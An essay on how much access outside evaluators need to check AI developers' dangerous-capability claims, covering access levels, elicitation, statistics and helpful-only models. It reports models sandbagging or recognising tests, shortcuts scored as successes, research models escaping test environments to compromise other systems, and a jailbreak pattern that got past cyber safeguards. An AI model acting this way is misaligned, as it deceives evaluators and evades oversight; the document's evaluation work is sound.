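# How much access outside evaluators need to check dangerous-capability claims about AI models

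## What an outside evaluator has to reproduce, and the levels of access

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind test their most capable AI models for the ability to cause severe harm, such as by helping someone build a biological or chemical weapon, break into computer networks, or automate AI research. These tests are called dangerous-capability evaluations, and the developers publish the results in documents that they usually call system cards or model reports. The results matter because most leading developers have adopted safety frameworks that require stronger protections for a model that crosses a capability threshold.

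AI developers sell the models they test, so governments, customers and researchers have reason to want an outside check. A small group of organisations does this work. METR measures how long a task AI agents can complete on their own, Apollo Research looks for deception, and SecureBio tests knowledge of dangerous biology. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models for their governments. All of them depend on the developer for access. An evaluator may get only the product that any customer can buy, a version of the model that does not refuse requests, or permission to train the model further. People in the field disagree about how much access outsiders need, partly because they have different ideas of what outsiders are supposed to check.

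### The parts of a result

Readers usually see a published result as one sentence saying that the model's score on a test was below the level of concern. A change in any of the following can change that conclusion: the exact version of the model, the safeguards that were running, the scaffold (the software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated steps), the set of questions or tasks, the number of attempts, the score with its margin of error, and the threshold the developer compared the score against.

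Developers often leave some of these out. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a reporting standard of 28 criteria for chemical and biological tests, on which 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies commented. Its examples show how easily people can mistake two different tests for the same one. A developer may test one snapshot of a model and release a later one, or it may alter a public test. For its o3 model, OpenAI changed ProtocolQA, a benchmark of laboratory-protocol questions, so that the model had to write an answer instead of choosing from a list. The change probably improved the test, but it meant that an outsider using the public version would have been running a different one.

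The scaffold and the number of attempts matter most for agents, which work through a task in many steps. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 did better on simulated hacking exercises when the scaffold condensed the earlier part of a long session while keeping the useful details. It also cites a cyber exercise in which the UK AI Security Institute raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Performance rose by up to 59% and was still rising at the largest budget. OpenAI recommends describing such a score as performance under one scaffold and one budget, and as a lower bound on what the model can do.

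Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its best performance. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that test AI models, argues that a capability claim that leaves out the elicitation is only a claim about one test configuration.

### Repeating a test, attacking it, and verifying the account of it

External reproduction means running the documented test again to see whether the result holds. According to a 2025 report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier AI developers, this takes a near-identical version of the model, the exact prompts and the scoring rubric. None of that requires access to the model's internals. Reproduction is still hard to arrange, because the scaffold or the test itself may be confidential and because the same model gives different answers on different runs. The Forum suggests focusing on results that are surprising or close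 to a threshold, and it notes that repetition often reveals coding errors or an unexpected sensitivity to small changes in wording. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that independent repetition also needs continued access to the same version after the developer has replaced it. Reproduction does not correct a badly designed test, because repeating the test faithfully gives the same misleading result.

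In a stress test, the evaluator tries to overturn the developer's conclusion. They choose the methods, so the developer's exact prompts hardly matter. To try different methods, they need a model that does not refuse, the ability to train it, a large budget and enough weeks to use them.

The evaluator also has to check whether the developer did what it says it did, including whether it tested the version it names and reported all its runs rather than only the favorable ones. Querying the model cannot settle this. The evidence is in logs, transcripts and internal reports, and in what the staff remember.

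Some outside work falls between these jobs. Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models, whose weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) anyone can download, OpenAI trained them adversarially to estimate the worst that a malicious user could do with them. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), few organisations outside the big developers have the infrastructure for such an experiment, so OpenAI asked outsiders to review the methods and results over several weeks instead of repeating the work. Their comments led to changes in the final procedure. This is decent evidence that reviewers can improve a test from documents alone, but nobody in this exercise tried to reproduce the result independently, so we don't know whether it would have held up.

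### Why "cannot" is harder to check than "can"

To show that a model can do something, an evaluator needs one good demonstration, which a specialist confirms by reading the transcript. Apparent successes can still be misleading. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the raw results implied that the model could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some shortcuts had been wrongly scored as successes, and without those the estimate fell to about 6 hours. A careful reader could find the error in the transcripts.

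To show that a model cannot do something, an evaluator has to generalize from a few trials to all the prompts, tools, budgets and extra training that an attacker might try. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025), which works out how a developer could argue that its model is unable to do harm, points out that this argument assumes the model is performing the task as well as it can. The assumption fails if the model refuses, if the scaffold is clumsy, or if the model sandbags (deliberately underperforms). From the outside, each of these looks like a low score, and each can produce a false negative, which is a finding that a capability is absent when the model has it.

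If a model's true success rate on a task were 10%, it would still fail 30 times out of 30 about 4% of the time (0.9 multiplied by itself 30 times), so 30 straight failures are quite compatible with a rate a little under 10%. An attacker with a 10% success rate needs ten tries on average, which could be good enough for a cyberattack, where success is obvious and failure may have few consequences. OpenAI therefore recommends reporting the expected cost of each success alongside the success rate. The 30 failures also cover only the setup the evaluator used, so they don't limit how often the model might succeed with a better scaffold.

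A partial solution is to use a test that is easier than the real task. If a model does badly on easy questions about laboratory troubleshooting, it probably cannot guide someone through the laboratory work. McCaslin and colleagues call the cut-off for this a "rule out" threshold. In their illustration, science undergraduates score 60% on a multiple-choice test. A model that scores below 60% very likely lacks the dangerous skill, while a higher score means only that the model needs further testing. This inference is sound as long as the safeguards are off and the model performs as well as it can. Once models pass the easy tests, the developer has to rely on judgement. In its report on Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic treated the model as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons but not as having crossed its threshold for novel ones. It called this "a much less clear judgment than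 for previous models". An outside evaluator checking such a finding has no single number to reproduce.

### The ladder of access

The lowest level of access is the public API, through which any paying programmer can send text to a model and receive its output. Evaluators can use it without the developer's cooperation. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations of two models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, V3 and R1, in which no company took part. But an evaluator using a public API tests the product, including its safeguards. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Classifiers (separate programs that scan the traffic) flag requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and the system then either refuses the request or passes it to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker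 model. A low biology score for Fable 5 could therefore partly reflect refusals and answers from Opus 4.8.

With a pre-release API, an evaluator can find something alarming while the developer still has time to delay the launch or strengthen the safeguards. The evaluator may also get checkpoints, which are snapshots of the model from different points in training. But the model can change between the test and the launch, so the finding may apply to a version that is never released.

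With the classifiers off, the evaluator interacts with the model directly, but the model may still refuse harmful requests because developers also train refusal into the weights.

A helpful-only model removes this layer too. OpenAI defines it as a model that will answer any request, even a harmful one, and produces it by a different final stage of training. In Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 5, the fully trained model refused a test of running online influence campaigns, so only the helpful-only version provided evidence about capability. That version attempted the test but remained well below what an autonomous operation would need. The extra training can also weaken a model's abilities. McCaslin and colleagues note that on two of OpenAI's chemical and biological tests the o1 model scored higher with its safety training than without it, and they recommend testing both versions.

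The raw chain of thought is the unedited reasoning that a model writes before it answers, which developers usually hide or summarise. It helps an evaluator judge whether a model that fails a task is unable to do it or is deliberately underperforming. Apollo Research gave GPT-5.5 questions in a setting where high scores might lead OpenAI to delete the knowledge or block the release. The model still answered correctly, which is reassuring. But in 52% of those samples, the reasoning contained moderate or stronger signs that the model recognised a test, compared with none of the comparison samples. Apollo could not have found this reason for doubt from the answers alone. Developers have begun to grant this kind of access more widely. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR raw chains of thought from their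 most capable internal models.

Token probabilities are the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next fragment of text. They are mainly useful for estimating success rates with fewer attempts. If a model gets a multiple-choice question right 40% of the time, an evaluator without token probabilities needs many attempts to estimate that rate, because the evaluator learns only whether each attempt succeeded. With the probabilities, the evaluator can read the 40% directly. This works less well when the model reasons at length before answering, because the probabilities for the final answer then depend on the reasoning that came before it.

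Fine-tuning access lets the evaluator train the model further on chosen data. The developer can run the training on its own servers, so the evaluator does not need to see the model's internals. A modest amount of training can undo refusals or bring out abilities that prompting missed. It also comes closer than prompting to what a determined attacker could do with a model that allows fine-tuning. But the results are harder to interpret, because the evaluator has to work out whether the model already had an ability or learned it from the training.

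Activations are the numbers a model computes as it processes an input, and gradients show how the output would shift if those numbers or the weights changed slightly. With access to both, an evaluator can search systematically for inputs that make the model fail, alter its internal state partway through a task, or look for signs of knowledge that its answers do not show. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that rigorous audits need this level of access. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that outside evaluators had not yet piloted such access on a closed model.

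The highest level of access is a copy of the weights. The evaluator can run the model on its own machines, and the developer can't watch the queries or withdraw the model later. But the copy adds surprisingly little testing power. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which an evaluator can run any process on the model through a controlled interface. In their comparison, this evaluator can use every technique available to someone who holds the weights, and lacks only the ability to take the weights away.

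### Information and time

An evaluator with deep access to a model may still know almost nothing about how the developer built and tested it. Charnock and colleagues therefore treat information as a separate dimension, covering training data, deployment, the developer's own evaluations and its safety measures. For each of these they describe minimal, substantial and comprehensive disclosure. For internal evaluations, minimal disclosure can be a bare assurance, as when OpenAI told METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own, while comprehensive disclosure means full reports and transcripts. Even small disclosures can change how an evaluator interprets a result. For example, a model may fail to answer a dangerous question because of its system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation. An evaluator who has not seen the prompt may wrongly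 conclude that the model is unable to answer.

Embedded evaluators, who work inside the developer, are at the far end of this dimension. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, describe the aim as access to systems, staff and documents comparable to that of employees who do similar risk assessments. In most outside evaluations so far, evaluators have instead tested checkpoints through an API, sometimes in a helpful-only version.

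The usual labels for access leave out time, so it is easy to overlook. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. In a few days, an evaluator can run existing tests and try some obvious prompts. Building a scaffold for the particular model takes longer, as does finding out why a task failed and rerunning it.

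These dimensions trade off against each other to some degree. Token probabilities save time because the evaluator needs fewer samples for the same precision, while a large set of internal documents is of little use to someone with five days to read it. But more of one dimension can't always make up for less of another. For example, a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour, is very hard to find by querying the model, even for an evaluator who has the whole training set.

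### How the classifications sort the same access

Casper and colleagues took their categories from software security. Black-box access means sending inputs and seeing outputs. Grey-box access adds limited internal information, and white-box access is full freedom to observe and change the system. They also add "outside-the-box" access, meaning documents, data, code and internal findings.

Charnock and colleagues combine model access, information and time into three access levels (AL1 to AL3), which they match to three standards in the EU code. AL1 gives evaluators black-box access and minimal information for at least 20 business days, including a helpful-only model, raw chains of thought and the ability to switch classifiers off. They suggest it for minor updates and low-risk models. AL2 adds fine-tuning, token probabilities, control over sampling and a detailed description of the developer's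 own test methods. They suggest it for models with a significant jump in capability, and think developers can clearly provide it today. AL3 adds activations, gradients and full internal reports over a longer period, for cases such as when a release decision depends on the result. A developer can also mix levels, for example by giving deep access to the model but little information.

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the British defence think tank RUSI, borrows the AL labels to rate security risks but does not keep everything the labels originally covered.

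| Kind of access | Casper and colleagues | Charnock and colleagues (January 2026) | Hurel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and final outputs | Black-box | Black-box, AL1 | AL1 |
| Raw chain of thought | Not listed | Black-box, AL1 | AL2 |
| System prompt | Outside-the-box | Minimal information, AL1 | AL2 |
| Token probabilities | Grey-box | Grey-box, AL2 | AL2 |
| Fine-tuning on the evaluator's data | White-box | Grey-box, AL2 | AL2 |
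| Gradients | White-box | White-box, AL3 | AL3 |
| Copy of the weights | White-box, full version only | Not part of any level | AL3 |

Casper and colleagues group fine-tuning with the techniques that need more than partial access. The January 2026 paper repeats their definition in its text, but its list of methods splits fine-tuning in two. Training on the evaluator's own data counts as grey-box, and it counts as white-box only if the evaluator also designs the loss function, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. The split makes practical sense because a developer can offer the simpler kind through an API without exposing anything inside the model.

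The disagreement over chains of thought is more awkward because both papers use the same label. A developer that promises "AL1 access" would have to give the evaluator raw reasoning under one paper's definition but not the other's. Anyone who reads that an evaluator had grey-box or AL1 access still needs a list of what the evaluator could do.

### An invented example

Suppose a developer has a 100-question test on a hazardous subject and treats 50 correct answers as the danger threshold. (These numbers are made up.) In its system card, the developer reports that a helpful-only model answered 40 questions correctly and concludes that the model lacks the dangerous capability.

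An evaluator puts the same questions to the public API. The model refuses 60 of them and gets 16 of the other 40 right, for a score of 16%. The evaluator has failed to reproduce the developer's 40%, although both numbers are accurate. Scaling up from the 40 answered questions would recover the developer's figure, but only because the refused questions in this example are exactly as hard as the rest. Real safeguards target the most hazardous questions, and an outside evaluator can't tell how the model would have done on them.

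With the helpful-only model, the evaluator also gets 40, which reproduces the developer's result. Better tools then raise the score to 48, which takes skill and time but no deeper access. The developer's conclusion is already in doubt, because a score near 50 on 100 questions has a standard error of about 5, so a 95% interval around 48 runs from roughly 38 to 58. Fine-tuning raises the score to 55. The stress test has now overturned the developer's conclusion, even though the reproduction confirmed the original score. But 55 has the same margin of error, so the model is not securely over the threshold either.

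If the developer's own staff had reached 55 in a run months earlier and left that run out of the system card, the evaluator could discover the capability by fine-tuning but would need the developer's records to find the omission.

Whether the last seven points should count is debatable. The training may have brought out knowledge the model already had, or the training material may have supplied it. If the developer never offers fine-tuning to customers and keeps the weights secure, an outside attacker could not make the same gain.

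## The case that querying the model is enough

A criminal who misuses a company's AI model through its public interface has the same limits as an outside evaluator with black-box access. If no input gets dangerous help out of the model, that criminal can't use an ability hidden in its weights. The main reason to think querying is enough is that the evaluator tests the system people can use, and an attacker could also have found anything the evaluator finds.

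The argument doesn't cover models whose weights anyone can download or steal, or models that customers can fine-tune. Refusals also complicate it, because a low score may reflect safeguards that an attacker could later get around. But most leading developers keep their best models on their own servers, and the argument is serious for those models.

### Why the finished model matters more than the recipe

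*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) makes the most careful case for black-box access. It covers AI audits in general, with hiring software as its running example, and compares four things a developer could show an auditor: the training data, the training procedure, the model's architecture without its weights, and the finished model.

An auditor can't work out how a model will behave from its training data, training procedure or architecture. Two developers can start from the same data, or use the same architecture, and end up with models that behave very differently. An auditor who sees these details can spot a suspicious choice, such as Facebook's decision around 2017 to give emoji reactions five times the weight of a "like" in ranking its news feed, which amplified emotional posts. But only the finished model gives direct evidence of how it behaves, and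 black-box access is the weakest form of access to the finished model. Cen and Alur conclude that every auditor should have at least black-box access.

Proponents also argue that querying lets an auditor try situations that have not yet come up, before anyone uses the system. The same test works on any model that takes the same kind of input, so the auditor doesn't need a new one when the developer changes the architecture. Querying also takes less money and technical skill than examining a model's internals. Because the developer reveals only outputs, it could plausibly let a hundred teams query a model, though it would not give them all the weights. A hundred teams will think of more inputs to test than one team will.

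One of Cen and Alur's claims is too strong for current language models. They say that black-box results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to an AI system's behaviour in practice, whereas a company's hiring staff can lie to an auditor about how they choose. But a model that recognises a test may behave differently during it, and Apollo Research found signs of such recognition in GPT-5.5. Cen and Alur do list manipulation of audits as an open problem.

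### Where Cen and Alur stop

Cen and Alur say black-box access is necessary but not sufficient in every context. Auditors can't use it to determine what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice, and often can't use it to explain a harmful output well enough for an injured person to seek redress. To fill these gaps, Cen and Alur suggest adding token probabilities or information from related open models. They think auditors often don't need access to the whole training pipeline.

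To decide how much more an auditor needs, they treat the audit as a statistical test. They write the requirement as a function g of the model f, and the model complies if g(f) ≤ 0. The black-box auditor has N pairs of inputs and outputs from which to judge this. Some requirements concern a rate. New York City's law on automated hiring tools, for example, asks how often the software selects people of different sexes and races. A random sample of applicants estimates that well, and Cen and Alur see no clear need for deeper access there. Another of their examples concerns a maximum:

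g(f) = (the largest loss over all inputs in a set S) − η

Here "loss" could measure how harmful an output is, and η is the most harm that the rule allows. The claim that a model cannot help someone build a weapon has this form. Cen and Alur don't discuss dangerous capabilities, but their definitions imply that checking an average is very different from checking a worst case. The average of a random sample approaches the true average as the sample grows, but the worst output in a sample only shows that the model's worst output is at least that harmful. The model's worst output may come from an input that nobody tried.

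The auditor's starting presumption also determines who has to produce the evidence. If the auditor presumes that the model complies, the auditor has to find evidence that it doesn't, and the developer does best by disclosing little. If the auditor presumes that it doesn't comply, the developer has to supply enough evidence to change the auditor's mind. A statistical test can reject a presumption but can't confirm one, so an evaluator who presumes that a model is safe, queries it and finds no evidence of danger has not shown that it is safe.

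### Skill, test design and statistics

Another argument for querying is that outsiders don't yet make full use of the access they have. Brookings, a Washington think tank, expressed a version of this view in the headline of a September 2026 article, *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence*. The article is about how to make outside evaluations useful now that key AI companies have committed to giving evaluators access to their operations.

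OpenAI's May 2026 playbook separates three claims that evaluators often treat as one. Each needs a different test, and a score from one kind of test is poor evidence for the other claims. To find out what a model can do, the evaluator should use the strongest scaffold and budget that a capable user would plausibly have. To compare two models, the evaluator should hold the tasks, scoring and budget fixed, even though this may understate what both can do. To test safeguards, the evaluator should use the strongest attack the assumed adversary could carry out.

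The playbook also lists ways a score can mislead. A model may have seen the tasks in training, so OpenAI suggests checking whether it can reproduce details of a task before solving it. A task may be impossible because a file is missing or the reference answer is wrong. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, similarly note that an agent may fail because the task is ambiguous or the scaffold is broken. Evaluators can catch most of these faults by reading transcripts.

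When the UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5, its experts found a single attack pattern that got the model to produce prohibited cyber content across the malicious requests OpenAI supplied. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a scaffold that applied the pattern automatically. Less skilled testers using simpler prompts could have concluded that the safeguards were sound.

OpenAI has an obvious interest in the view that evaluators' skill matters more than their access, since that view spares the company from opening its models further. But OpenAI doesn't fully hold it, because it gives METR and Apollo Research reasoning traces that ordinary customers don't get, so that they can judge deception and sandbagging.

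Others with less at stake also see a shortage of methods. The network of government AI institutes that ten members founded in 2024 is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and it concentrates on measurement. Its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) says that governments and businesses will need high-quality measurement science and evaluators. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of AI systems escaping human control, and that companies don't make standardised claims that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. Staff time is also short. METR warns on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that because of limited capacity it may measure a public model late or not at all, although it could query any of them.

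This suggests that many teams would gain more from better tests than from gradients, though a skilled team might still benefit from deeper access.

### What outsiders have settled by querying

Queries can show that a model has a capability. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations, in a programme called Project Glasswing, because it considered the model's hacking abilities too dangerous for general release. As evidence it described software flaws the model had found, some of which maintainers had already patched. In *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*, the company Vidoc Security tested two models that anyone could buy access to, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on patched examples from five pieces of software. It used an open-source coding agent and gave each model three attempts per case.

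Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both found the flaws in FreeBSD and Botan in all three attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 also found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD every time, while GPT-5.4 never did. Both models only partly succeeded on FFmpeg and wolfSSL. Scanning a file cost less than $30.

This is good evidence that public models could already recognise some of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, but weaker evidence about Mythos Preview, which Vidoc could not query. Vidoc also pointed the models at files it knew contained a flaw, which is easier than searching a whole codebase, and it didn't try to build the full attack Anthropic had described for FreeBSD. Vidoc sells security software, so it benefits if readers conclude that the workflow matters more than the model.

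Query access alone would have answered some of the open questions about Mythos Preview. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* points out that Anthropic published how often its contractors agreed with the model's severity ratings (89%) but not how often the model flagged sound code as vulnerable. An outsider could have measured that false-alarm rate by querying the model.

Querying is also the natural way to compare different developers' models on the same test. An April 2026 paper, *Systematic Capability Benchmarking of Frontier Large Language Models for Offensive Cyber Tasks*, ran ten models from seven providers on the same 200 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to retrieve a hidden string. Every model had the same environment, with more than 100 security tools. Claude 4.5 Opus solved the most challenges, and the choice of model and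 tools affected the results most. System cards rarely allow such a comparison because each company tests its own models in its own way. The essay *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* notes that methods and trial counts also change between releases, and it proposes that third parties run the published tests with one standard method.

The UK AI Security Institute gives every model a fixed limit of 2.5 million tokens per task when it measures cyber ability over time, and says that this understates what the models can do. Its figures are useful for ranking models but are a poor basis for deciding whether one is safe.

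Finally, an outsider can check whether a published score holds for the released model if the test is public and the developer has fully described its setup. The model version is easy to get wrong. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber tests and put Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. Some people had concluded that Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5, partly because they were looking at scores from an early checkpoint, which was much weaker than the version Anthropic gave to its partners. Scores on several of the older tests were also too close to the maximum to separate the two models.

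### How many attempts a comparison takes

Suppose a developer reports that its model solves 40% of a set of hacking tasks, and an outside team wants to distinguish this from a true rate of 30%. By convention, the team accepts a 5% risk of seeing a difference where none exists and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real one.

If each side makes n independent attempts, the difference between the two observed rates has a standard error of √(0.45/n), where 0.45 is 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.6. To count as significant at the 5% level, the observed difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors. To clear that bar 80% of the time, the true difference has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it, or 2.8 in all. Setting 2.8 × √(0.45/n) equal to the gap of 0.1 gives

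n = 0.45 × (2.8 / 0.1)² ≈ 353

So each side needs about 350 attempts. A gap half as wide, 35% against 40%, needs nearly 1,500.

Both the developer and the outside team need to run enough attempts. If the developer's 40% came from only 50 attempts, its standard error is about 7 points, and an outside team with unlimited attempts still could not reliably detect a gap smaller than about 19 points. More access to the model doesn't help with this. The developer has to run more attempts, or let outsiders rerun its side of the comparison.

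Vidoc's three attempts per case look like too few by this standard. Even if one model succeeds all three times and the other never does, the difference is not significant at the 5% level on the usual exact test. When two equally good models succeed in three of six attempts between them, all three successes come from the same model one time in ten. Three successes do prove that a model can find the flaw, but three failures are only weak evidence that it can't.

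The attempts also have to be independent, and repeated attempts at the same task are not. According to the blog Future Ethics, the US standards agency NIST has warned that evaluators confuse a model's accuracy on the particular questions in a test with its accuracy on that kind of question in general. Suppose a team tries 35 tasks ten times each. Those 350 attempts are plenty for a claim about those 35 tasks. But if attempts at the same task have a correlation of 0.5, they provide only as much evidence about hacking tasks in general as about 64 independent attempts would. Adding new tasks would improve that evidence more than repeating the same ones.

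Cen and Alur point out that having many teams creates a statistical problem. If twenty teams each test a harmless model at the 5% level, the chance that at least one raises a false alarm is 64%. Someone then has to repeat that team's test on fresh data.

### Rate limits, bans and retired models

The money and time needed for a plan of 350 attempts depend on the size of each attempt. At Vidoc's price of under $30 a scan, the plan would cost less than $10,500. At 2.5 million tokens per attempt, it would use 875 million tokens and take about 15 hours on an account with a provider limit of a million tokens a minute (an invented figure, for illustration). But the institute's largest attack simulations used 100 million tokens per attempt. At that size, the plan would use 35 billion tokens, take 24 days of continuous running under the same limit, and cost $70,000 for one model at an illustrative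 $2 per million tokens. Charnock and colleagues warn that rate limits may prevent evaluators who have only the commercial product from getting statistically significant results.

The provider may also close the account, because 350 attempts to break into a practice network look much like an attack to an automated monitor. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding third-party AI research* notes that companies can restrict researchers' accounts and that many block certain requests. A ban halfway through shrinks the sample, and if the most alarming requests triggered it, the completed attempts will lean towards the milder tasks and the score will mainly reflect those.

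The model may also change during the run. If the provider updates it after 12 of the 24 days, only half of the attempts test the intended version, and the chance of detecting the gap between 30% and 40% falls from 80% to a little over 60%. If the provider withdraws the old version, the team can't run the remaining attempts on it. Providers also shut down testing tools. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI scheduled its Evals platform, which customers used to run tests, to close on November 30, 2026.

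A developer could remove most of these obstacles without revealing anything about the model's internals by giving evaluators registered accounts, higher limits, free credits and dated model versions that stay available for a year. Defenders of black-box access can fairly say that developers should try this before anyone concludes that querying has failed.

### Inputs nobody tried

The main objection is that a black-box result depends on which inputs the evaluator thinks to try. Charnock and colleagues argue that sampling cannot efficiently cover the space of possible inputs. The size of that space supports their argument, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ different prompts of just 20 tokens.

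Attackers have to search the same space of possible inputs, so the evaluator doesn't have to cover all of it, only search it better than they do. Evaluators can also choose each input based on the previous answers, and Cen and Alur note that this adaptive searching makes a test more powerful. This is a good argument when the evaluator is skilled and there are few attackers. It is weaker for a popular model, because attackers outnumber evaluators, have months instead of weeks, and can share a prompt once one of them finds it.

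The search also gets easier as tools improve. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, the research institute RAND describes giving participants the leading chatbots of August 2025 and eight hours to work on hard capture-the-flag challenges. Both novices and technically trained users found the challenges very difficult. People with no cyber expertise can now solve all of them with Claude Code, a coding agent that anyone can install. Newer models and the agent each account for some of that change, and both became available through ordinary public access. A 2025 evaluation that found novices couldn't solve these challenges would have been out of date within a few months.

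A failure to find a capability therefore shows little about setups other than the one tested. Even 350 independent failures in a row, which put the success rate on attempts of that kind below about 0.9%, leave better scaffolds and larger budgets untested. In *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the UK AI Security Institute tested seven models on simulated attacks on a corporate network and an industrial control system, and performance kept rising with the computing budget without a plateau. A careful evaluator can still report that a skilled team with a stated budget did not succeed. That result helps in judging the risk from attackers with fewer resources, but it doesn't show that the model lacks the ability.

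Outside evaluators also can't query a model that the developer has not released. In a 2026 *Science* article, *Who checks what AI can do?*, Holz discusses disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that research models had got out of their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. He credits the companies for reporting this, but notes that nobody outside them could have discovered, reproduced or verified what had happened. A pre-release API would let outsiders test such a model earlier, but they would still need the company's logs to find out what it had already done.

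## The case for models without safeguards and for fine-tuning

A low score from a commercial model may reflect its safeguards rather than its abilities. Evaluators who want deeper access usually first ask the developer to separate the effects of the two, and many also ask to fine-tune the model.

The UK AI Security Institute asks developers for the version they plan to release, a helpful-only version, the ability to switch safeguards on and off, and a fine-tuning API. It also asks for regular technical discussions with the developer's own testers, who know how to get the best performance out of the model. The Institute has to estimate how dangerous the model could be and judge whether the safeguards are good enough for that level of danger.

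### How developers make a helpful-only model

A developer can switch off a model's classifiers for one evaluator's account, but removing the model's tendency to refuse takes further training. Going back to an earlier snapshot often doesn't work. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that developers may train a model for helpfulness and refusal at the same time, so there may never have been a finished model that didn't refuse.

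OpenAI has described how it makes a model without safeguards. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) took a nearly final version of gpt-oss-120b and trained it further with reinforcement learning that rewarded complying with unsafe requests. After mild tuning, the refusal rate was near 0%, and the model did about as well as before on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. OpenAI used the same process for ChatGPT agent.

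Other companies have used vaguer terms. Bowen and colleagues complain that Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version of its Claude 3 and 3.5 models without saying how often it refused, and that Meta described tests "without guardrails" in which the models still refused. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* is stricter, calling a model "railfree" only if the filters are off and the model has no learned habit of refusing.

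A model with its filters off and its refusal training intact is useful for some tests, but it is a poor choice for measuring what the model can do. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests (attempts to trick the model into giving harmful help) without the production safeguards to measure how well the model resists by itself.

### What refusals do to a score

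In April 2026, OpenAI switched off its biological content filters for SecureBio's tests of GPT-5.5 but left the refusal training in place. The model refused almost no questions on three of SecureBio's four question-and-answer tests and about 5% on the fourth. But it refused often on most of the tasks in ABLE, a protein-design exercise for agents, and SecureBio said the few remaining attempts made it hard to draw conclusions.

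Two months later, SecureBio also had a railfree version of GPT-5.6 Sol. One of its tasks measures whether an agent can get genetic sequences past the screening that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. The launch candidate refused outright, so testing it alone would have produced a score of zero. The railfree version got the highest score SecureBio had recorded, although the method it used was already known and would be inconvenient for a real attacker.

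Evaluators without a railfree model sometimes score only the questions the model answered, as if the refused ones were equally hard. If a model refuses a fraction r of the questions and gets a fraction s of the rest right, its score on the whole test without refusals could be anywhere between

(1 − r)s  and  (1 − r)s + r

GPT-5.2 Pro refused about 16% of SecureBio's World-Class Bio questions and scored 63.2% on the others, so its score without refusals could be anywhere from 53% to 69%. GPT-5.5 scored 53.2% on the same test, but the scores corrected for refusals don't show how far behind it was. Claude Opus 4 refused over 90% of a test about dangerous human pathogens, so its possible scores span at least 90 points, and its corrected score is almost no guide to how it would do on the whole test.

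Refusals can also hide partial successes. GPT-5.5 sometimes refused a task but then offered an "alternative" that met many of the original task's criteria. On one ABLE task, every run included a refusal statement, yet the model still scored above zero. Evaluators who count refusals as failures or discard them will therefore miss some dangerous help, so someone has to read the transcripts.

### Testing before and after safeguards

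Bowen and colleagues argue that developers should publish results for the model both with and without safeguards, because either result alone can mislead. If a model can help with a chemical weapon but reliably refuses to, a test with the safeguards on makes it look harmless, so the developer might publish the weights or fail to protect them from theft. If a model can't help with such a weapon but doesn't refuse requests to, a test with the safeguards off makes it look fine, and the developer may not notice that its refusal training is weak until a later model has the ability.

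They tried this on four models: OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. They had no helpful-only versions, so they estimated ability from about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions mild enough for ordinary models to answer. To measure safeguards, they had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests and kept the 39 that a classifier marked as unsafe.

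| Model | Accuracy on the chemistry questions | Compliance with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

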